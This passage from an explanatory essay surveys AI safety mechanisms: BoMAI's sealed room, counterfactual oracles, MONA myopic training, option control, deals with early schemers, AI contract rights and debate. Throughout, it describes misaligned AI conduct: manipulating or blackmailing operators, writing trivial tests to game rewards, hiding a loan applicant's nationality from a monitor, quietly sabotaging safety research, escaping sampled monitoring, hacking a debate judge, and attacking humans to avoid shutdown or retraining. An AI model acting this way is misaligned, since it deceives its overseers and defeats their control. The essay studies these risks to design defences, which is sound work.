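3. If β is small enough, the agent will very probably, from some episode onwards, never again favour a theory that needs more memory than the true one.

The second step is the weakest. It seems plausible that tracking a room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone, but a program might save memory on some unimportant detail of the room and use it for a crude model of the outside world. The assumption is that this can't happen once a program is accurate enough.

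The evidence that larger environments take more memory is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, identifies the smallest neural network that had performed above the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. The network's widest layer had between 8 and 24 units on tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units on the two tasks with 24 variables. This fits the idea, but it compares different tasks instead of one room with and without its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to settle the matter.

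The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true theory is among those the agent considers. To be sure of including the true theory, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it. Its designers hope that a practical system could borrow its features, as the game-playing program AlphaZero drew on older theory about searching for the best move.

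The theorem's guarantee also holds only eventually, with no indication of when. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period is safer than it sounds, because the agent can quickly learn that opening the door means no more reward, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems reasonable for an agent that starts out ignorant, but less so for a language model trained on much of the internet before its first episode.

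### The human mentor

BoMAI also needs to discover what earns high scores. If it experimented freely, it might do something disastrous to find out what happens. So in some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all of its actions. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over an episode.

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's expected scores eventually match or exceed the mentor's. They speculate that the agent will do far better than the mentor, because no human learns everything they could from what they observe.

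The mentor is there to make the agent useful. The proof that the agent becomes unambitious holds whatever actions it takes. A smaller β helps make the agent unambitious, but it also makes the true theory less likely at the start, which weakens the limit Cohen and colleagues can prove on how often the agent needs its mentor.

### What happens to the person in the room

"Unambitious" means the agent has no use for power outside the room. It still has reason to influence Mina, because she types the scores. If it understands that flattering her, wearing her down or giving her a false argument would get her to type a row of 1s, it will do so. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, and Cohen have debated how dangerous such manipulation could become.

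Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers even when they are wrong. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the error later and adjust the system. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless Mina gives it high scores, and it wouldn't care enough about that world to call the damage off. But the agent would have to rely on her to carry out the threat, so she could defeat it by doing nothing when she leaves.

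That works if Mina recognises the threat. She might also leave with a harmful idea that the agent taught her only because it led her to give higher scores. The agent wouldn't have aimed to cause harm outside, but myopia doesn't prevent such side effects.

In one variant, two agents debate in the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In an ordinary debate, each agent could gain by seizing power and settling the argument in its own favour. The sealed room removes that incentive. Each agent can also challenge the other's misleading claims, but Mina still has to judge who is right.

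### Building the room

The argument also requires that Mina's actions during an episode cannot change the outside world in ways that affect her scores before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that might achieve this. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. She types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus. Cohen and colleagues say that the operator would face much less risk than a coal miner or an astronaut.

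They assume that information can travel only by matter waves such as sound, by pieces of matter, by light or by gravitational waves. The hardest of these to block is sound passing through the glass box's supports. They propose weakening this sound and then masking it with noise. They also consider whether Mina could send a message by moving to block neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

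This list is impressive, but any physical effect missing from it would be a way out, as radio waves were for Bostrom's sealed AI. BoMAI does have one advantage over Christiano's box, which had to contain an ambitious system for as long as the system ran. BoMAI has an incentive to use a leak from its room only if outside help could raise its scores before the episode ends.

The greater practical difficulty is the wide access that Christiano expects companies to give their AI systems. An agent couldn't run Mina's shop, for example, if it could only talk to one person in a vault.

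### Which tasks fit inside an episode

Mina must be able to score an answer before she leaves. Multiplying two tables is an ideal task, because she can check the result in the room with Freivalds' test. A sales plan for next year is much harder to score, since she can reward only how good it sounds. She could leave, try the plan and return knowing more about what works. She could also spend another episode asking for the best argument against it. Cohen and colleagues suggest repeating this so that the operator gradually becomes a better judge. This may help, but the agent is as likely to aim for what sounds good in its criticisms as in its plans.

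The rules of the room can discourage good advice. Suppose Mina develops chest pains in the second round and asks whether she should see a doctor. If the agent tells her to go, it scores zero for the rest of the episode, so it has an incentive to reassure her.

Cohen and colleagues describe another variant, which rewards the agent for helping people make accurate predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator states how likely she thinks some future event is, and the agent tries to make her estimate match what will happen. This would normally give the agent a reason to influence the event, so its designers have it predict the future record of events as though its actions had no effect on it. The agent then has a reason to inform the operator, though its safety again depends on what it believes about its own influence.

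### Answers that nobody reads

A myopic agent still has a reason to manipulate whoever scores its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) remove that reason for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose Mina asks an oracle to forecast a company's profit. In 99 cases out of 100, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows her the answer. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the actual profit and scores the forecast against it. If F is the profit and o is the oracle's answer, the reward could be

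R = −I(F − o)²,

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the profit it would expect if nobody read its forecast.

The oracle would gain nothing from a message that persuades Mina to release it. If she reads the message, the oracle has already received a reward of zero. If the message is erased before she reads it, it scores badly as a forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes and effects, in which the actual world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

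The design also prevents self-fulfilling prophecies. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could instead announce 10.5 and be right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this. A small neural network trained on 26 fictional companies learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when nobody read the forecasts, but its published forecasts remained wrong because people reacted to them.

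Such errors can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. It also proposes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning.

The counterfactual oracle has costs of its own:

- It learns only from erasures. At a rate of one in 100, Mina would have to ask about 100 questions for each piece of feedback.
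- The automatic system must be able to find the true answer, and the oracle must have no way to manipulate it. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer is erased.
- Mina can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If she acts on the second answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world free of oracles.

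Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This also depends on the oracle being myopic, because one that planned ahead could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. If five bits is the longest message known to be safe, asking two oracles for five bits each could produce a dangerous ten-bit message. Mina would have to check and reward the first oracle's answer before asking the second.

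### Training real models to be short-sighted

BoMAI's short horizon is part of the procedure it uses to choose actions, whereas the behaviour of current AI systems comes from training neural networks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a short-sighted training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the agent's current and future rewards, while MONA uses only the action's immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

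Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 point for valid tests and another if the program passes them. The program is certain to pass trivial tests but has only a 60% chance of passing thorough ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests, with an expected 2 points against 1.6. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them. The overseer might add 0.5 points for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones, which makes the first step worth 1.5 points with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones.

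Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. Ordinary training produced high measured rewards but poor programs, because the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA produced lower measured rewards, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a second experiment, an ordinarily trained model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes so that it could use the information in a loan decision without a monitor noticing. In a third, which used much simpler agents on a grid, an ordinarily trained agent learned to block a camera and collect a reward twice. MONA avoided both tricks. The experiments show that the method can work, but the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three experiments to contain a tempting trick.

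The MONA paper also proves a result much like BoMAI's. Under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the current approval score. It may therefore try to mislead the overseer within a single step, and sycophantic answers remain a problem.

The proof is about the incentives that training creates, and a trained model may have other aims. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues add that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A short-sighted training objective is some evidence that an agent is short-sighted, but a developer who relies on it is again making a claim about what the agent values.

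MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify the loss.

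A developer could recover some of that performance by basing approval on actual outcomes. But approval would then reward an agent for steps that make later results look good, including interfering with the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though the training was still short-sighted.

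## The case that mechanisms need only bind early, limited systems

BoMAI's sealed room and MONA's short-sighted training both try to remove an agent's reasons for acting outside the game. Another reply leaves the agent's aims alone and relies on its limits. The auctioneer doesn't need rules that would stop every conceivable bidder if Carla and Dev are the only people bidding and neither can get past the inspector. Developers could likewise use incentive mechanisms only on AI systems that are good enough to be useful but not good enough to beat the mechanism. The argument has four premises:

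1. Some useful AI systems have few actions outside the designed game, or only weak ones.
2. Developers can know where those limits lie.
3. Within those limits, incentives can make complying the system's best option.
4. The work of these systems helps people prepare for stronger ones.

If all four are true, a mechanism can be worth having even though a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would easily defeat it. The claim that mechanisms need *only* bind early systems also requires the preparation to succeed, so that people have another way to make the stronger systems safe.

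### Plans people can't think of and plans they can't recognise

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Carlsmith compares an AI system's best "rogue" option, meaning an attempt to gain power it isn't supposed to have, with its best alternative. The system goes rogue when the rogue option looks better to it. Developers can make that option less likely to succeed or make cooperation more attractive. Carlsmith calls both approaches "option control", as opposed to "motivation control", which changes what the system wants.

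He thinks the main difficulty is that advanced systems may have plans that people couldn't have come up with themselves, and so can't block in advance. The systems may also have plans that people can't recognise as harmful while the system is carrying them out, in which case watching the system doesn't help.

A plan can be hard to foresee but easy to detect, or the reverse. Suppose Mina's shop agent reaches the bank account through a chain of software faults that no engineer would have found. If it then sends 10,000 to a stranger, her bookkeeper can still see that something is wrong. Mina could also easily imagine her agent overpaying a friendly supplier, yet be unable to tell which of 500 invoices contains the overpayment. Carlsmith adds that people may be unable to block every plan even when they could have thought of any one of them. A robber hired to guard a painting might realise that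 the museum has far too many weak points to fix, and that another robber could exploit most of them while looking innocent.

Recognising a harmful plan is usually easier than thinking of every possible one beforehand, which is one reason Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems short of superintelligence. If people can recognise every harmful plan that a system can produce, it matters less that they couldn't have predicted some of them. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take, but can still make people much better at dealing with what comes next. He expects that controlling a superintelligence in the same way would require superhuman help, and he thinks it would be very risky to get that help from AI systems that might collude with the superintelligence.

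Even a recognisable plan can succeed if nobody looks in time. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system needs five bad actions to escape and its developers check one action in a thousand, so it has a 99.5% chance of escaping undetected. If the escape takes a thousand actions, that chance falls to 37%. But a system that takes all thousand in one night may escape before anyone reads the alert. Abilities may also be uneven, so a system that is worse than people at most tasks could still hide a particular kind of attack from them. Whether a system's out-of-model actions are weak therefore depends on where it runs and who is watching, as well as on how capable it is.

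### When complying is the best option

Suppose that an agent gets C from complying. If it departs from the rules, it gets G if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and loses L if it fails. Departing is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and the agent complies when

C ≥ pG − (1 − p)L.

Adding L to both sides gives C + L ≥ p(G + L), so the agent complies as long as

p ≤ (C + L)/(G + L).

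Carla's auction is a special case of this formula. Honest bidding was worth 20 to her, and a successful bribe was worth 85. Failure cost her the bribe of 15 and the fine of 160, so L was 175. The formula gives 195/260, or 0.75, which matches the earlier result that the inspector has to catch at least one alteration in four.

The table shows how the threshold changes:

| C | L | G | Highest p at which the agent complies |
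|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 331 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 540 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

When success becomes ten times as valuable, the designer has to pay the agent about 33 times as much, or make the penalty for failure more than 13 times as large, to restore the original threshold.

A more capable agent can raise p and shrink L, as Carla did when she weakened the inspection and hid her money. It also tends to have a higher G, since it can do more with the same money or computing power. The designer sets C through what she offers and part of L through what she can take away. She can lower p through permissions and monitoring, and lower G by keeping valuable things out of the agent's reach.

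All of these quantities are the agent's own estimates. An agent that overrates its chances may try something hopeless and do damage on the way, so a designer who only just meets the condition isn't safe. The condition also has to hold for every departure the agent could attempt, however small. Suppose quiet sabotage would be worth 12 to the agent, which gets 10 for complying and loses 40 if it fails. It will sabotage the work if its chance of success is above 50/52, or about 0.96, so a 98% chance is enough. Raising its payment from 10 to 12 removes the temptation, because complying is then worth as much as successful sabotage and carries no risk. Payments are therefore a cheap way to prevent small betrayals, while preventing large ones requires a low p.

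Threatening the agent with worse punishments would raise L, but Carlsmith is very wary of this. He expects AI systems to have interests that matter morally, and thinks powerful agents threatening one another is one of the worst ways the future could go. He is more open to withholding a benefit from a system that misbehaves. If the agent stood to lose only that benefit, L would be zero and the threshold would be C/G, which is 0.1 when G is 100 and 0.01 when G is 1,000. Designers who share his concerns have to rely mostly on generous offers and keeping p low.

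### Buying cooperation from an early schemer

An agent that complies only because it can't win may still do harm. Redwood Research illustrates this with a story set in 2028. A model called CoCo-Q automates all of a company's software engineering. It would like to seize power but knows it can't, so it never tries. Instead it occasionally sabotages safety research in ways that are hard to notice. Nobody learns that it is misaligned, and the company later deploys CoCo-R, a misaligned successor that can do all of the company's AI research. This eventually leads to an AI takeover.

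Redwood Research thinks that a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this. In return for compensation, CoCo-Q might demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging research, report security holes or reveal the signals its copies use to collude. Redwood counts a misaligned system as "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. At that probability, with C at 10 and L at 40, the agent complies unless success is worth more than 4,960 to it.

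An early schemer has poor alternatives to a deal with humans. It should expect a more capable model to replace it soon. It can't negotiate with that model, which doesn't exist yet and may have different goals, whereas humans can make it an offer now. The schemer could still help the later model take over and hope for a reward, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city and hoping the conquering army will be grateful.

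Such a deal can work even if the AI system wants as much of the future as it can get. Suppose that without a deal it has a 1% chance of controlling the future, people have a 50% chance and a later AI system has a 49% chance. If the early system gives up its own attempt and helps people, their chance rises to 70% and the later system's falls to 30%. In return, people promise the early system 5% of whatever they end up controlling. It can now expect 3.5% of the future instead of 1%, and people can expect 66.5% instead of 50%.

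Many systems might settle for much less than resources on the scale of the universe. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal thinks the case for deals is extremely strong because some schemers may get little extra value from having that much. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that if a system's wishes take almost no resources to satisfy, the developer may be morally obliged to satisfy them unconditionally. The developer would then have little to offer in exchange for help.

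### Whether the system can believe the offer

Redwood Research regards credible human promises as the main bottleneck. In the example above, the system should accept only if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that people will keep their promise, because 29% of 3.5% is about the 1% that it gives up. People can compensate for doubt by offering more, but an offer that is too generous is itself hard to believe.

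Current law makes bargains with AI systems harder, since a system isn't a legal person and can't sue a company that breaks its word. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. The company would donate money to the foundation and earmark it for that system. The system would have to trust the trustees more than it trusts the company. Much of the payment would wait until people have better tools to check whether the system kept its side of the bargain, so the company would need to keep records of what the system did, and probably keep the system itself.

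Negotiating is also risky for the AI system. If it reveals that it is misaligned, the company keeps that information, while the system by default forgets the conversation. The company could then use the information to retrain the system. Bergemann and colleagues' model excludes this risk by assumption.

Carlsmith distinguishes keeping a promise to an AI system from giving the system evidence that the promise will be kept. He is fairly optimistic about providing that evidence, because capable systems tend to be good at working out what is really going on. But developers often test models with invented situations, including fake chances to misbehave, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Anthropic told a model that, if it revealed its true goal, Anthropic would deploy it and let it spend at least three-fifths of its time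 coding. As he understands it, Anthropic didn't follow through. He suggests setting aside a communication channel that neither users nor staff ever use to lie to the model.

Promises are easiest to keep when they offer short-term rewards inside the company, such as better working conditions. But these rewards appeal mainly to an agent's short-term aims, and agents with long-term aims are the most likely to want power. A promise about the distant future would suit them better, but few people can make one. *A taxonomy of barriers* notes that "all of humanity" can't negotiate together, and that the people with access to an AI system may have no authority over the things it wants. One reader objects that governments would strongly disapprove of companies bargaining with systems they know to be misaligned.

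*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. A company could pay a model to stop underperforming on a test, for example, and see the result at once. This kind of deal seems the most practical, though it achieves less than CoCo-Q's full cooperation would.

### Contract rights and a larger threat

Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply similar reasoning to more dangerous systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They distinguish low-power systems, which people can reliably control, from high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity. Their argument is about the wide range in between, where a system might escape human control but would take a serious risk by fighting. They place the AI systems of early 2026 in the low-power group, but the security incidents later that year make that judgement harder to accept.

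Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the courts and police will back the company up. A system that expects this has a reason to strike first. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it, and an attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Shutting down or retraining the system counts as a human attack. The human payoff comes first:

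| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Several obvious remedies fail. Threatening the AI system with legal penalties adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contractual peace treaty can't be enforced, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. A right not to be shut down makes the system better off only by making humans correspondingly worse off, and people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems improve.

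Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful harm, as corporations already can. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each bargain makes both sides a little better off, and an attack would end all future bargains.

To see how this changes the game, let T be what each side expects to gain from future trade if both remain at peace. Ignoring a peaceful opponent is now worth 3,000 + T, which beats the 5,000 from attacking once T exceeds 2,000. But if the other side attacks, hitting back still brings 1,000 and ignoring it brings nothing. Trade therefore adds a peaceful equilibrium without removing the violent one. If x is the probability that the other side stays peaceful, ignoring it is at least as good as attacking when

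x(3,000 + T) ≥ 5,000x + 1,000(1 − x), or x ≥ 1,000/(T − 1,000).

When T is 3,000, each side has to be at least 50% confident that the other will stay peaceful, but when T is 11,000, 10% confidence is enough. The rights therefore make peace more rewarding and, by increasing the gains from trade, also reduce the amount of trust that peace requires.

The argument holds only if humans remain worth trading with. Salib and Goldstein think this could last a long time, even after AI systems surpass people at every valuable task, because of comparative advantage. If an hour of an AI system's computing time earns 1,000 in drug design, the system loses by spending that hour on bookkeeping that a person would do for 15. But this compares hiring people with doing without them, and a system considering an attack would also count the land and electricity it could take. Once those are worth more to it than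 human labour, T no longer protects anyone. Salib and Goldstein accept that a high-power system may need nothing from people. Even in the middle range, small contracts require courts that a capable litigant can't corrupt, which brings back Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians.

### Testing mechanisms by prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether mechanisms change what AI models choose. It contains 1,535 stories, written with the help of an AI model, in which two parties each choose between two actions without knowing what the other will do. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while a rival state makes the same choice.

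The stories follow six standard games. The prisoner's dilemma is the most common, with 490 stories, followed by Chicken with 379. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. In the 317 Stag Hunt stories, cooperation is best for both sides but risky for a side that tries it alone. The rest include games in which the two sides mainly need to match each other's choice, and a few in which their interests don't conflict.

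Cobben and colleagues then added each of five mechanisms to all the stories, in four different wordings, and tested six models:

| Mechanism | What the added text told the model |
|---|---|
| Message | The other party says it will take the cooperative action |
| Contract | The other party has signed a binding agreement to take it |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you take it |
| Penalties | You have both signed a contract, and you will pay heavily if you don't take it |
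| Payments | The other party will pay you to take it |

Without a mechanism, the models' joint choices gave the highest total payoff in 62% of cases. All five mechanisms raised this figure on average, by between 3 percentage points for contracts and 31 for the mediator.

In Chicken, however, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. A driver who knows that the other has to swerve does best by going straight. The prompts told each driver that the other had to swerve, so both often went straight. The contract in the prompt bound only the other party and gave the model no reason of its own to cooperate, which may also explain why contracts helped so little overall.

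The mediator's success is harder to attribute to incentives. A recommendation doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma should ignore it. The models probably cooperated more because a respected expert told them to. This cooperation is welcome, but it depends on the models' good behaviour, which incentive mechanisms are supposed to work without. Other results suggest that this behaviour is fragile. When Cobben and colleagues showed models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, the models reached the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time on average.

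The experiment also tests play only inside the game. A model could choose only between two actions, so it could not forge the contract, mislead the mediator or take the payment and then break the agreement. The payments and penalties were part of a story, so the model gained and lost nothing by them. In terms of the threshold, C and L were fictional, and there was no outside action for p to apply to. The results are useful evidence about how models respond to descriptions of incentives. A proper test of the third premise would have to offer a model a real reward that it will act to obtain, leave open a way to cheat and see whether the model cheats.

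### How long the window stays open

Even if incentives work on early systems, developers may not have such systems for long. Suppose that C is 10, L is 40 and G is 1,000, so the agent complies while p is below about 0.05. If p starts at 1% and doubles every four months, it passes the threshold after about nine months. Raising the payment C from 10 to 100 adds only about six months, because p grows exponentially while the threshold rises roughly linearly with the payment.

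*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes an extreme case in which deals are always either unnecessary or impossible. One model might be so easy to control that the developer gets everything it wants from the model without a deal. The model's immediate successor might be so capable and ambitious that no credible offer, even $100 billion, would satisfy it.

Usefulness and danger also tend to rise together. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned system's prospects improve drastically once it can do all of a company's AI research. The same ability would help it plan a takeover, and people would oversee less of the work. Yet systems that can do research could also help most with making stronger systems safe.

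Supporters can answer that the amount of work matters more than the number of months. In the CoCo-Q story, a few researchers direct large fleets of AI agents, each about ten times as productive as the engineer it replaced. Nine months of such work might equal many years of ordinary research. Developers can also lengthen the window by holding back a system's dangerous abilities or strengthening its monitoring, as long as competition doesn't stop them. These answers are reasonable, but they assume that developers will notice when the window is closing, which depends on how well they can measure a system's limits and how long those limits last.

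### Handing over to stronger systems

Work done by early systems helps only if people can use it to make later systems safe. Carlsmith thinks reliance on option control should be temporary, and that developers will need a "mature science of motivation control" by the time they build superintelligence. He hopes to use each generation of trusted systems to help make the next one trustworthy. Nobody has yet shown that this works through to superintelligence, and small risks add up with each handover. If each of five handovers has an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance that all five go well is only 59%.

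The incentives are also weakest where the help matters most, because that work is hard to check. A developer can check a reported security hole by trying to exploit it, and can check a model's confession that it underperformed on a task by having it do the task properly. A new theory of how to align AI systems is much harder to check, and this is the kind of work CoCo-Q sabotages.

Paying the early system later, when people have better tools, gives it a stake in humans staying in control, since it gets nothing if a later system takes over. It therefore has a reason to do good research. But the developer has to decide whether to rely on that research before the payment is due, and withholding the payment won't help if the theory is wrong and the next system takes over.

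The fourth premise looks more secure if it claims only that an early system could help by providing a warning. If CoCo-Q had shown its developers that it was misaligned, they could have held back CoCo-R without any new theory of alignment. A warning is also easier to trust than research because, as Carlsmith observes, a system that falsely claims to be misaligned in order to help AI systems take over is misaligned anyway. Such a system might still lie about the nature of its misalignment to confuse researchers, and the company's leaders would still have to act on the warning.

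The ambitious form of the premise requires people to judge safety research from a system that may deliberately mislead them. If they can't tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive, neither a low chance of physical escape nor a generous payment will protect them.

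## Whether the people who judge and run a mechanism can be manipulated

Debate is the best-known proposal for helping people tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced it in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that two AI agents arguing against each other would let a person judge answers that nobody could have worked out alone. Whether this works depends partly on what the agents can do to the judge, and this is the first point on which supporters and critics of incentive mechanisms disagree.

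### Two agents and a judge

Suppose two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a judge. The judge picks as the winner the agent that gave her the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and the agents can't both gain by agreeing on a lie.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where Mina should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that Mina's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Mina follows this single line of argument until it reaches something she can check, without seeing a full list of the arguments for each place. She relies on each agent to attack the other's weakest point.

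In theory, this lets Mina judge claims she could not fully check herself. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing over a single number, which Mina can test. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle the same large class of problems that interactive proofs cover.

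With human judges, the proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the paper's central claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper reports a small test of this claim with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns to reveal. It identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels and 88.9% after a debate, but only 74.4% after a debate in which the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false answer in advance.

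Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds. For example, a liar could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels. The honest player could not show the dark gap that rules out an 8. The liars did well by targeting this weakness in the judge.

Early tests with human judges gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which debates about a short story didn't make judges more accurate, and a 2023 experiment in which they did. The 2023 debates ran longer, and the judges could ask questions but couldn't read any of the story.

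### When an agent attacks the judge

A lie gives Mina a false belief, but she can still listen to the reply. Irving and colleagues also consider a "mind hack", in which a powerful AI system uses text to get a person to do something dangerous. They doubt one short sentence could do this. If an attack needs many sentences, the other agent has time to point it out and win.

Wei Dai and Michael Cohen argued about this while discussing BoMAI, the short-sighted agent in a sealed room. Cohen said that an agent in an ordinary debate could gain by getting the operator to build another AI system that would take over the world, replace the operator and settle the debate in its favour. BoMAI's room would remove this incentive, but each agent would still have an incentive to influence the judge.

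Dai then described a problem for the judge. Suppose Alice is losing and tells Mina that Bob is hacking Mina's mind and that she must stop reading his messages. If Mina asks Alice to explain, the explanation could itself contain an attack. If Mina asks Bob for his side, she risks the attack Alice warned her about.

Cohen suggested that when a debater asks Mina to stop reading the other side, she should stop and flip coins that give the debater who asked a 25% chance of winning. This discourages false alarms, because a debater with a better than 25% chance of winning would reduce it by raising one. But Dai pointed out that the accused debater then wins 75% of the time, even if it really was attacking her.

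Suppose the agents are evenly matched, so that each wins half of their honest debates. Bob attacks, and his attack succeeds with probability h before Alice can object. Otherwise she objects and Mina flips the coins. Bob's chance of winning is

h + (1 − h) × 0.75.

That is 75% if his attacks never work and 80% if one in five works. Either way he does better than by debating honestly. Alice can make the same calculation, so Dai expected a race to hack the judge first.

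Changing the coins' odds doesn't solve the problem. If the agent that objects wins with probability r, and an attack works with probability h, an attacker wins with probability 1 − r(1 − h). To bring this down to an honest agent's 50%, r has to be at least 0.5/(1 − h), which is 50% if attacks never work and 62.5% if one in five does. But even at 50%, a liar who would have won only 5% of the time can win half the time by raising a false alarm. The coins can't both deter attacks and discourage false alarms, because their odds are the same whether or not there was an attack.

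Cohen replied that he had meant the rule to stop a losing agent from making false accusations, not to stop attacks. To deal with attacks, Mina should make Alice answer Bob's statements rather than ask to end the conversation. If exposing an attempt to mystify the judge is easier than mystifying her, Alice will succeed and Mina will punish Bob.

Dai thought this assumption ruled out a large class of possible weaknesses in the judge. He compared them to a buffer overflow, a software bug in which an overlong message spills into memory that the program uses for something else, which can let an attacker take control of the program. A warning from somebody else doesn't help if the program keeps reading the attacker's messages. Dai couldn't find an argument for the assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen said he didn't have much to add.

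Dai seems right that the argument has a gap. The evidence that lies are easy to refute comes from judges who can still weigh a refutation, and an attack might remove that ability. But his analogy doesn't show that people have a weakness like a buffer overflow, or how much text an agent would need to exploit one.

He was less worried about hypnosis than about harmful ideas that the operator might take out of BoMAI's room and spread, such as a worldview that implies giving the agent full marks. Cohen proposed having a second operator watch the first and end the session at any sign of hypnosis. If that failed, he said, the developers could change the design and try again. Dai replied that patching the design after each failure makes it more likely that they will eventually encounter a catastrophic kind of manipulation. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely to occur merely as a side effect.

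### How persuasive current systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The table gives the results in points on that scale, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political:

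| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, while the other leads come from a pooled estimate.)

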